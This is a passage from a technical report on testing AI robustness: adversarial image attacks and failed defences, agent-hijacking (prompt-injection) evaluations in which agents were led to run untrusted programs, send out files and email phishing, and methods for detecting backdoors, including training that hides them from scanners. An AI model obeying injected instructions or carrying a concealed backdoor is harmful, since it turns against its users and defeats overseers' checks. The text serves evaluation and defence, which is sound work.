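The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each colour value to increase the loss. The step moves every value by a small amount α in that direction, and "clip" pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from where it started. With α = 2 and ε = 8, a colour value that starts at 120 can rise to 122, 124, 126 and 128, but the next step leaves it at 128.

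This search gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Every failure it finds is certain, because the tester has the misclassified image in hand, but an image that survives may still have an adversarial version that the search missed. (Certification methods use proofs to get a lower limit instead.) A weak search therefore makes a model look better than it is. Mądry and colleagues' results for a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network illustrate how much:

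| How the tester produced the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 87.3% |
| 7 steps, using a copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |
| 7 steps, using an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| 1 step, using the network itself | 56.1% |
| 7 steps, using the network itself | 50.0% |
| 20 steps, using the network itself | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. A tester who had used only adversarial images made with an ordinary model would have concluded that attacks barely affect this network.

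More steps or more starting points might lower the figure further, so the tester needs a reason to stop. Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of two datasets and ran the search from 100,000 random starting points per image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they granted that rare points with much higher loss might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for this model. Three years later, a stronger set of attacks measured the accuracy of the paper's CIFAR-10 model at 44.04%.

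### Why published defences kept failing

PGD follows gradients to find inputs that the model gets wrong. If a defence makes the gradients useless, the search gets stuck and the measured robust accuracy rises, even though the adversarial inputs still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand attackers with white-box access, but without proof. Seven relied on what they call *obfuscated gradients*. Some of these put a step with no usable gradient in front of the model, such as a filter that cleans up the image. Others added randomness, which made each gradient a noisy estimate, or chained together so many computations that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large.

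Athalye and colleagues then adapted an attack to each defence. They used a smooth approximation where a step had no gradient, averaged over many runs where the defence was random, and reformulated the problem where the computation was too deep. The attacks reduced four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy, and the others to 5%, 9% and 55%. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, which is consistent with its original claim.

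An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces is an *adaptive attack*. Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a test has been too weak:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- An attack with black-box access does better than one with white-box access.
- Attacks fail on some images even with no limit on the change.
- Random guessing finds adversarial inputs that the gradient search missed.
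- A larger permitted change does not raise the attack success rate.

Each sign is a contradiction, since an attacker with more steps, information or freedom should never do worse. The list helps catch bad tests, but researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof of a good one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that some defences obfuscate gradients without showing any of the signs, so passing the checklist does not prove that a test was good. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

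Evaluation practice did improve. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no papers on defences tried adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences from three major conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one below what had been claimed, in most cases to that of an undefended model. They contacted the developers of all 13, and everyone who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

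The attacks that broke these defences needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. The original evaluations failed because some teams reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised a quantity that was a poor stand-in for success, so even a perfect search could have ended on an image that the model labelled correctly. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then made the model's output jump, which left the gradients useless for guiding an attack but did not remove the adversarial inputs.

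For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and code, formed a hypothesis about why the original attack had failed, built a simple attack to test it, and revised the attack if it did not work. No single attack would have broken all 13 defences, and they conclude that this kind of evaluation cannot be automated. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that they broke all 13 does not show how often defences fail in general. But all 13 had passed peer review, and most of the papers included an adaptive evaluation. A developer's statement that a system "withstood adaptive attacks" is therefore weak evidence unless outsiders can see what those attacks were and how hard the testers tried.

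Defending a model is hard partly because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to argue that no method does. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews this history and finds that the cycle of proposed and broken defences continues. Adversarial training has held up, but it scales poorly to large models, gives little protection against kinds of change not used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The network in the table above reached 95.2% accuracy on unchanged images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

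### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Custom attacks on every new defence take expert time, and their results are hard to compare. AutoAttack is meant as a standard test. It runs four attacks, a mix of white-box and black-box, and a model counts as robust on an image only if all four fail. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The leaderboard also accepts results from custom adaptive attacks, and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

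Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish a demonstration with the RobustBench software that shows how combining attacks helps. It tests an adversarially trained model on 50 images. Simple PGD gives a robust accuracy of 58%. The demonstration then runs two of AutoAttack's four attacks in turn. The model labels 46 of the unchanged images correctly. The first attack breaks 19 of those and the second breaks one more, which leaves 26 out of 50, or 52%. The complete AutoAttack gives 59.53% for the same model on the full test set, which shows that 50 images are too few for a reliable figure. The margin of error at that size is about 14 percentage points either way.

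The best results in the software's tables, as of 22 May 2026, were:

| Test | Permitted change | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 per colour value | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Models with ordinary training score 0.00% on both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests. Progress has been slow. The top CIFAR-10 score on the RobustBench leaderboard was 65.87% in late 2020, and the newest models in the 2026 tables date from 2024. The early leaderboard also shows that a standard test can catch weak defences. One defence that ICLR accepted in 2020 had an accuracy of 93.79% on unchanged images but 0.26% under attack, and k-Winners-Take-All scored 18.50% under attack.

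Croce and colleagues argue that a tester can mostly estimate robustness without the custom attacks that Tramèr and colleagues recommend. The two positions are compatible because RobustBench accepts only models that have usable gradients, do not behave randomly, and do not run a search while classifying. These rules exclude the designs that most often cause automatic attacks to overestimate robustness. They also exclude many real products, which may combine a model with filters, random sampling and other software. The argument for custom attacks still applies to those products.

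Another criticism concerns the permitted change. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors recognise almost all of AutoAttack's images at the default setting of 8/255, so a real attacker who used those images would rarely succeed. It also finds that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. The detection result is a fair warning against reading robust accuracy as a real-world failure rate. It is a less convincing case for relying on detectors, because an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it as well. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner showed that adaptive attacks could evade ten proposed detectors. If a product uses a detector, the tester should attack the model and the detector together.

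Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how a model handles changes outside the permitted set. In RobustBench's example of heavy fog, a model with ordinary training labels 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while three adversarially trained models label 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, but a buyer whose cameras work in fog would choose the wrong model by relying on the leaderboard.

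### Testing language models and agents

Testers of language models have no agreed equivalent of ε. An attacker can usually write anything, at any length, so testers have no small set of permitted changes to search. Text also comes in whole tokens, so a tester cannot change a word slightly, the way they can change a pixel value by 2 out of 255.

Testers also have to check for *agent hijacking*, also called indirect prompt injection. Unlike a jailbreak, which comes from the user, this attack comes from a third party who hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents are vulnerable because they receive the developer's instructions and outside data as one combined input, with no firm boundary between them.

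The easiest test to run is a fixed set of attack prompts. Anyone can rerun it on each new version of a model and compare the results, which helps catch updates that reopen an old weakness. But the set covers only attacks that someone has already written down. Once it is public, developers can also train on it, so a better score may not mean that the model resists other attacks any better.

An automated attacker is a program, often another language model, that proposes a prompt, reads the reply and tries a variation. With white-box access, it can also use gradients to decide which tokens to change. It covers far more prompts than people could write, and it adapts to the model under test. But it searches only in the ways its designers thought of, a weakness that Tramèr and colleagues found in image attacks, so a failed search may reflect a badly chosen goal or a search that got stuck.

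In *red teaming*, people attack the system themselves. An expert can notice an odd refusal, guess its cause and invent a new approach, much as Tramèr and colleagues did with image defences. But experts are expensive, and a small team has only so many ideas. Public competitions bring in hundreds of people with different ideas and a reason to keep trying. However, participants choose where to spend their effort, so a model may look strong because few people attacked it seriously.

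Fixed sets have proved especially misleading. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, measured the difference in 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent that used the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Anthropic released in October 2024. CAISI ran the tests in AgentDojo, a public test environment from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task from the user and encounters data containing an attack, which succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

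The model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor had, and the strongest of them worked only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then held a red-teaming exercise to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks, and the strongest worked 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the agent's setting.

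The same model was hijacked 11% of the time with existing attacks and 81% with new ones. A company that had run only the existing attacks would have seen a large improvement over the previous version and might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The percentages describe a model from 2024 and don't show how often a current one would be hijacked. The gap between old and new attacks is the more lasting finding, and it matches what happened to image defences. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported the same pattern for published language-model defences, most of which failed against adaptive attacks despite strong results in their original evaluations.

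CAISI staff also spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's test scenarios and adding attacks with more serious goals, such as running an untrusted program, sending out a user's files in bulk, or emailing personalised phishing messages to everyone the user was due to meet. They could often get the agent to do each of these.

### Success depends on the number of attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

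1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300.

If a tester repeats an attack 300 times without success, the 3 ÷ n rule from the discussion of random tests gives 95% confidence only that the attack works less than about 1% of the time. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the true rate has to be below about one in 10,000, and the tester needs roughly 30,000 attempts without a success to show that. Even then, the result applies only to the attack the tester repeated.

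Real attempts are often not independent. In an experiment with five attacker tasks, CAISI tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the probability of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, and the average would have been practically 100%. Some attacks must therefore have worked almost every time and others almost never. Because testers can't calculate the success rate over repeated attempts from the single-attempt average, they have to repeat the attacks to learn what a persistent attacker can do.

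The average also didn't show how harmful the successful attacks were, so two agents with the same average could pose very different risks. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. Attempts to make the agent download and run a malicious script were dangerous and often succeeded. Attempts to steal a large amount of data succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that the damage would be serious enough to need attention anyway.

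Competition results also need careful interpretation. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, with at least one success against each model.

Even a fairly resistant model would probably fail at least once in a test this large. Split evenly, 250,000 attempts come to about 19,000 per model, and an attack method that worked once in 5,000 attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in that many tries. The differences between models are more informative. The number of successful attacks varied sharply, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Some of the variation may come from how participants divided their time, but it gives buyers a reason to compare models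 on security separately from capability.

After the contest, researchers tried the successful attacks on other models and in other scenarios. Some families of attack worked widely. Attacks that had succeeded against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester who collects attacks from weak models will therefore tend to overestimate how well a strong model resists attack. Similarly, adversarial images made for an ordinary classifier rarely fooled Mądry and colleagues' hardened one.

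### Who decides whether an attack worked?

To test an image classifier, a program compares the output label with the correct one. With an agent, a program can often check what happened in the simulated environment, such as whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. This is one reason results for agents are easier to trust than results for chatbots.

It takes judgement to decide whether a chatbot's answer gives real help with a forbidden request. The answer might agree to help but contain nothing useful, or refuse and then give the information anyway. People judge such cases best, but they can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers usually have a language model do most of the judging.

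Small errors by the judge can swamp a low success rate. Suppose that an attack truly works on 50 of 10,000 attempts, or 0.5%. The judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. It then reports 45 real successes and 199 false ones, for a rate of 2.4%, almost five times the true one. If the tester knows both error rates, a correction is simple:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

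Here that is (2.44% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 0.5%. To estimate the error rates, people have to check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including cases it counted as failures. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If an attack fails all 100 times it is tried, a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes still has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success.

Missing a successful attack is more dangerous than counting a failed one as a success. A judge that overlooks harmful answers in an unusual language or format will miss the attacks that use them, and an automated attacker that relies on the judge will abandon approaches that were working.

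### A protocol for a sound test

Suppose a company wants to test an assistant that reads employees' email and can send messages. Lessons from both fields suggest six steps.

1. The tester writes down the threat model: who the attacker is, what they can reach and what counts as harm. Here, an outsider can send emails to employees but cannot see the assistant's replies or its weights, and the harm is any confidential text that leaves the company. The tester attacks the complete product, including any filters around the model, in the version that employees will use.

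2. The tester sets the attacker's budget before starting, in attempts, working hours and computing power. If an outsider could realistically send 100 emails before anyone noticed, results for a single attempt are not enough. The report gives the success rate for one attempt and for 100, separately for each kind of harm.

3. People who understand the defences attack them. They begin with known attacks, then study why those failed and design new ones. It helps to give them more access than the real attacker has, such as the filter's scores. If they fail even with this advantage, the result is stronger, and if they succeed, the tester can check whether the attack also works without it. The warning signs for image models have a counterpart here: if attackers with more information or more attempts do worse, something is wrong with the test.

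4. The tester keeps two things back. Some of the email tasks stay hidden from the people who write the attacks, as in CAISI's exercise, so that the final figure doesn't depend on attacks that fit only a few examples. Some of the successful attacks stay hidden from the developers. If developers fix the product with all of them in view, a retest cannot show whether they removed the weakness or only blocked the examples.

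5. The tester measures the judge's errors on a sample that people have labelled, and reports the corrected rate next to the raw one. The tester also measures how well the assistant does its ordinary work, because an assistant that ignores every email would never be hijacked. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for a public version of that test, lists usefulness and resistance to attack as separate things to measure.

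6. The report states what nobody tried. A useful summary for this assistant might read: "Three testers spent 80 hours. Their best attack worked on 4 of 200 held-back tasks at the first attempt and on 19 within 100 attempts. We did not test attachments, images, languages other than English, or attacks spread over several emails." A reader who knows that most of the company's invoices arrive as attachments can then see that the test left out the likeliest route.

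## How are backdoors found in classifiers, and how well?

Someone checking a model for a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off. Classifiers make the problem easier because their output is limited to a fixed list of labels. If a traffic-sign model has 43 labels, an attacker has 43 possible targets, and a tester can try each one. Most detectors for classifiers either search for a trigger that forces a label or look for traces of tampering in the weights.

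### Working backwards to the trigger

*Trigger inversion* means working backwards from a model to an input pattern that would activate a backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues published the best-known method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains its central idea, that a backdoor acts as a shortcut between labels. To make a clean classifier label every image "speed limit", a tester normally has to change a large part of each image. If an attacker has trained the model to output "speed limit" whenever a small yellow square appears, adding that square is enough.

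The tester needs white-box access and a set of clean images. For each label t, Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern Δ, which holds colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each position in the image. Together they change an image x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. An optimiser then adjusts both to

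minimise over m and Δ: average over clean images x of L(f(x′), t) + λ · ‖m‖₁

The loss L is small when the model gives the altered image the label t. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of all the mask values, so it measures how much of the image the pattern covers. λ sets the balance between making the pattern work on nearly every image and keeping it small.

After repeating this for every label, the tester has one mask size per label and checks whether any is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

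anomaly index = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

If the sizes are normally distributed, the factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes the usual rule, which is to treat a trigger as genuine if its index is above 2.

Suppose a model with ten labels gives mask sizes of 96, 100, 104, 98, 102, 99, 101, 97, 103 and 20. The median is 99.5, and the median distance from it is 2.5. The last label's mask size is 79.5 below the median, so its index is 79.5 ÷ (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 21. No other label has an index above 1.3. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would put the last label only about 3 standard deviations from the mean, because the outlier lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation.

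Real results are rarely this clear, and a threshold of 2 is not very strict. If the mask sizes of a clean model followed a normal distribution, each label would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. The chance of at least one false alarm would be about 21% with 10 labels and about 63% with 43. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports that Neural Cleanse can be unstable, with false alarms and missed backdoors, and may need careful tuning for the dataset, the model and even the trigger, though testers can't tune for a trigger they don't know.

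A successful search gives the tester a pattern that other people can try on the model and use to repair it. To repair the model, they add the pattern to clean images, keep the correct labels and retrain. But the search may find a pattern that works without matching the attacker's trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns that retraining on such a pattern removes the backdoor much less effectively.

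### When the search fails

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger works on images of any class, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). If the yellow square only affects stop signs, no small pattern will make the classifier label all images "speed limit", and the target label's mask will look normal. A tester can search for a trigger for each pair of original and target labels, but 43 labels would require 1,806 searches instead of 43.

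The method also assumes a small trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* reports that the method becomes less effective as triggers grow. A trigger such as a sepia filter covers the whole image, so there is no small mask to find.

Even 43 searches take time, and *SoK* (2023), an evaluation of backdoor triggers in image classifiers, notes that datasets with many classes can require a prohibitive amount of computation. K-Arm, a method that Reese and colleagues describe in TrojAI's final report, saves time by not finishing every search. It repeatedly picks one label to search, favouring those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. Some of its picks are random so that it doesn't stop searching the right label too early. In one model, the target label's mask was still larger than many others after several rounds of optimisation, but eventually became the smallest.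 K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with methods that search every label in full.

Text classifiers need a different search because a tester can't change a word by a tiny amount. PICCOLO, another TrojAI method, represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. An optimiser can adjust these gradually until the model misclassifies the sample sentences. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most probable words, so it doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, whose length the tester doesn't know. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, it reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9.

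All these searches follow gradients, so an attacker can try to make them fail, much as obfuscated gradients misled people testing image defences. Researchers at Indiana University Bloomington did this with GRASP, a training technique that changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger. The backdoor still worked, but gradient-based inversion no longer found it. Finding no backdoor is therefore weaker evidence that a model is clean when a potential attacker is capable than when they would have known nothing about the detector.

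### Looking for traces in the weights

*Weight analysis* looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights, without running the model on any input. One simple version uses the last layer of a classifier, where each label has its own row of weights. If a trigger sends every image to one label, that label must respond to a much wider range of features than the others, so its row tends to accumulate large positive weights. The tester adds up each row and checks whether one sum is an outlier. This works for triggers that affect all classes, but the sums also vary in clean models, by amounts that depend on the model's design and training data.

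Most weight analysis therefore relies on reference models. The tester collects or trains many models, some clean and some with known backdoors, and computes the same features for each, such as the mean, spread and extreme values of the weights in every layer. An ordinary classifier then learns which combinations of features indicate a backdoor. It is called a *meta-classifier* because it classifies models rather than images.

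How well a detector works depends heavily on the features it uses. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) compared the average size of the weight matrices in clean and backdoored image models from one TrojAI round. The two groups overlapped so much that this measure did no better than guessing, even though a backdoored model might be expected to have larger weights overall because it must react strongly to a small trigger.

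Using individual weights worked better. Reese and colleagues describe a method that lists all the weights of a model as one long vector T and estimates the probability of a backdoor as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · T + b))

Here w and b are numbers learned from the reference models. A model can have millions of weights, but the tester has at most a few hundred reference models, so the method keeps only the 1,000 weights that individually best separate clean from backdoored models. It also subtracts the weights of a clean reference model, which leaves mainly the changes made by later training.

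The comparison has to match weights that have the same role. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the order of the weights but not what the model computes, so the thousandth weight may have unrelated roles in two models trained from different random starting points. Sorting the weights in each layer by size before comparing them raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers trained from scratch. For a group of models from TrojAI's September 2022 image round, whose weights were already well aligned, sorting discarded useful information and lowered ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

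A trained meta-classifier is fast: one team's version needed less than an hour to process all the models in six of seven TrojAI rounds. But it produces only a probability, with no trigger to test. The method also requires building suitable reference models, and an attacker who knows which features the classifier uses can try to keep those features normal. One of the TrojAI teams suggests using weight analysis to screen many models with little computation, then trigger inversion to confirm the suspicious ones.

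### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI was the largest test of such detectors. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the programme in 2020, and the final report is dated January 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. The test team produced 19,264 models, about half of which had backdoors. The models covered image classification, object detection, text tasks, malware detection, game-like environments and, later, general language models.

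In each round, competing teams received a public set of labelled models for developing their detectors. NIST kept a test set and a holdout set hidden. Teams submitted each detector as a container, a package with all the software it needs, and NIST ran it on the test models with no internet connection. This prevented anyone from examining those models by hand and passing on the answers. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so they might still have learned about the test set from their scores. NIST used the holdout set to check for this.

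The test team also tried to prevent detectors from succeeding for the wrong reasons. A badly trained model makes consistent mistakes that can look like a backdoor, so the team aimed for high accuracy in all models. It also trained them to resist adversarial inputs, because a pattern that fools a clean model can look just like a trigger. The team designed many of the triggers to be hard for Neural Cleanse to find. Some affected only one class, worked only in one part of the image, or worked only in one colour. Others were photo filters that changed the entire image.

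The organisers first ranked teams by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 99.9% probability of having a backdoor receives a penalty of 6.9, compared with 2.3 at 90%. Teams spent much of their effort adjusting these probabilities instead of separating clean models from backdoored ones. In a malware round, the submission with the best cross-entropy gave every model a score of either 0 or 0.92 and had a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another submission from the same team had a worse cross-entropy but a ROC-AUC of 0.992. The programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure.

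### Results by domain

The best ROC-AUC that the teams reported for the two approaches in selected rounds was:

| Task | Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Answering questions about a text | September 2021 | 0.92 | – |
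| Answering questions about a text | August 2023 | – | 0.97 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | December 2022 | – | 0.99 |
| Detecting botnet traffic | February 2024 | – | 0.72 |

These are strong results for detectors that weren't given the trigger, but the two object-detection rounds show how much the scores depend on the test. The August 2022 round used two model designs and a single dataset, and the method based on individual weights scored 0.96. In February 2023, with several datasets and more varied designs, none of its seven versions scored above 0.56, which is close to guessing. Trigger inversion's score fell by only a few hundredths. A meta-classifier relies on differences learned from reference models, whereas trigger inversion tests how the particular model behaves.

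Some successful detectors used neither approach. One team studied agents trained to cross a grid while avoiding lava, and measured how strongly small changes in their observations affected their choices. In one example, a clean agent gave strong negative weight to moves towards the lava, while a backdoored agent did not. The detector reached 0.99 in the original environment and, without tuning, 0.98 in a version with randomised layouts.

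In the April 2024 round on language models, two teams scored a perfect 1.00, partly because of how the test team had built the models. The test team had fine-tuned them on fixed trigger phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", which the models memorised. Given only "mercury", a model would complete the phrase, so a detector could find the trigger by looking for memorised text. In later rounds, the test team used backdoors that changed the meaning of an answer, for instance by adding an advertisement for an invented product.

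Half of the test models had backdoors, which matters when applying these figures to real models. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a TrojAI round, 90% of the models it flagged would have backdoors. If 10 out of 10,000 downloaded models had backdoors, it would flag 9 of them and 999 clean models, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct, although its ROC-AUC would be the same as in the TrojAI round.

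### How far the results carry over

To test how well detectors worked outside the round they were built for, NIST ran submissions from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team did well on models from its own round, December 2020, but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round, but never did equally well on all three rounds. Adapting detectors to a different domain, such as from images to text, took substantial new work.

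Some detectors had also memorised their training models. In the February 2021 round, one team made three submissions in a row that scored very well on the public models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, well enough to beat the round's target. The submissions NIST examined did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had probably not learned the test set through repeated submissions.

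Detectors also did better on some kinds of model than on others. To find which training settings mattered most, NIST fitted a decision tree for each good detector that predicted from a model's settings whether the detector would classify it correctly. In the August 2022 object-detection round, detectors correctly classified 94% of models trained for fewer than four passes through the data, but only 75% of those trained for longer. In the September 2022 image round, they correctly classified 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of the rest.

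The effect of a model's accuracy changed direction between rounds. In August 2022, detectors did worse on object-detection models that were less accurate on clean images (79% compared with 87%). In February 2023, they did worse on the more accurate ones (79% compared with 90%). NIST measured accuracy on different sets of images in the two rounds, which may explain the reversal. The test team also had few models to analyse, about 300 in the February 2021 round out of some 900 million possible combinations of settings. These patterns are therefore more useful as a warning that error rates vary than for predicting a particular model's error rate.

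Size is a clearer problem for weight analysis, which became less accurate as models grew when the dataset and type of trigger were held fixed. A backdoor has to change some weights noticeably in a small model, but a large model can spread the same effect over many tiny changes. Larger models also produce more features, so the meta-classifier needs more reference models to avoid overfitting, and each of those takes more compute to train. The public set for one early language-model round contained only 12 models.

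Weight analysis is easier when the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a known original, because the tester can subtract the original's weights and examine only the changes. The buyer needs a trusted copy of the original, and the comparison doesn't help if the supplier trained the model from scratch or if the original already had the backdoor.

### Combining detectors

Because the teams used different methods, a research group at Johns Hopkins University tested whether combining the teams' detectors improved accuracy. For each round, it trained a set of decision trees to combine the scores from each team's best submission into one. The combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in 10 of 11 rounds. In December 2020, for example, it reduced cross-entropy from 0.300 to 0.204, where guessing gives about 0.69. The exception was August 2020, when the combination had a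 cross-entropy of 0.334, compared with 0.324 for the best single detector.

Some of this gain may come from better-adjusted probabilities rather than better separation of clean and backdoored models. The decision trees also learned from labelled models in the same round as the test models. A company checking an unfamiliar kind of model wouldn't have such labels, so it should expect a smaller improvement. Still, detectors that fail for different reasons can catch backdoors that others miss, so running several is a sensible precaution if the company has the computing time.

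### False alarms from natural trojans

False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Clean models can contain natural trojans, which are shortcuts learned from clean data, and trigger inversion finds these as readily as planted triggers. In object detection, some clean models had patches that fooled them more than 50% of the time. The patterns the scanner reconstructed for real backdoors often worked only 50–70% of the time, so success rate alone could not distinguish natural trojans from planted backdoors. The scanner therefore also used the model's confidence in each detected object.

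Ex-Ray, a filter for such false alarms, compares the suspected trigger with the ordinary difference between two classes. Suppose that a scanner has found a patch that turns "speed limit 30" into "speed limit 80". Ex-Ray takes three steps:

1. It finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations can be swapped between clean images of the two signs so that the model's labels swap as well. These neurons mostly respond to the first digit, the only thing that differs between the signs.
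2. It does the same for images of the 30 sign with and without the patch.
3. If the two sets of neurons overlap heavily, the patch probably just looks like an 8 to the model, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If they differ, the alarm stands.

Adding Ex-Ray improved Neural Cleanse's overall accuracy by 25% and another scanner's by 17–41%. However, an attacker could design a trigger that uses the natural difference between two classes, and Ex-Ray might then filter it out. A buyer should also want to know about the patterns Ex-Ray filters out, because a natural trojan is still a flaw.

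### Backdoors that fire less often

An attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor in the hope that it is harder to detect. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on nearly every image, so it may miss a trigger that works on only some of them. The attacker may lose little, since a backdoor that works on 10% of independent attempts has about a 97% chance of working at least once in 32 attempts. Reese and colleagues also cite BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of backdoored language models, in which even backdoors with low success rates made jailbreaks much more likely to succeed.

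### What TrojAI did not test

Only 194 of the 19,264 models, or about 1%, were language models, and the largest of these had 9 billion parameters. The programme did not test detectors on reasoning models or on agents based on language models, which came into wide use after it ended. Its text triggers were words and phrases. The test team did not try a textual equivalent of the photo filter, such as a writing style that runs through the whole prompt.

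The programme also left out backdoors built into a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and operations). Reese and colleagues argue that a buyer can find these by comparing the architecture with published designs. Neural Cleanse would be a poor substitute, because it found none of the backdoors in the experiments in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*. The programme also mostly excluded screening training data for poison.

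Despite the perfect scores in one round, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. An auditor checking a classifier has a short list of labels to try, but a language model can produce practically any text, and its trigger may be an abstract idea or an earlier event in the conversation.

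## Can scanners find backdoors in large language models?

Trigger inversion suits classifiers because the tester can search for a trigger for each label in turn. A language model has no such list of targets. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token answers, and some harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, don't correspond to any one answer.

Even if a tester guesses the attacker's target text, a search for inputs that produce it will often succeed on a clean model, because practically every language model has adversarial inputs. In a classifier, the tester can judge whether a trigger is unusually small by comparing it with those needed for other labels, but open-ended text has no obvious set of answers for comparison. Searching blindly for the trigger is also impractical, because there are more than 10²² possible five-token sequences. Scanners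 for language models therefore need some clue that narrows the search.

### Sleeper Agents, the standard test case

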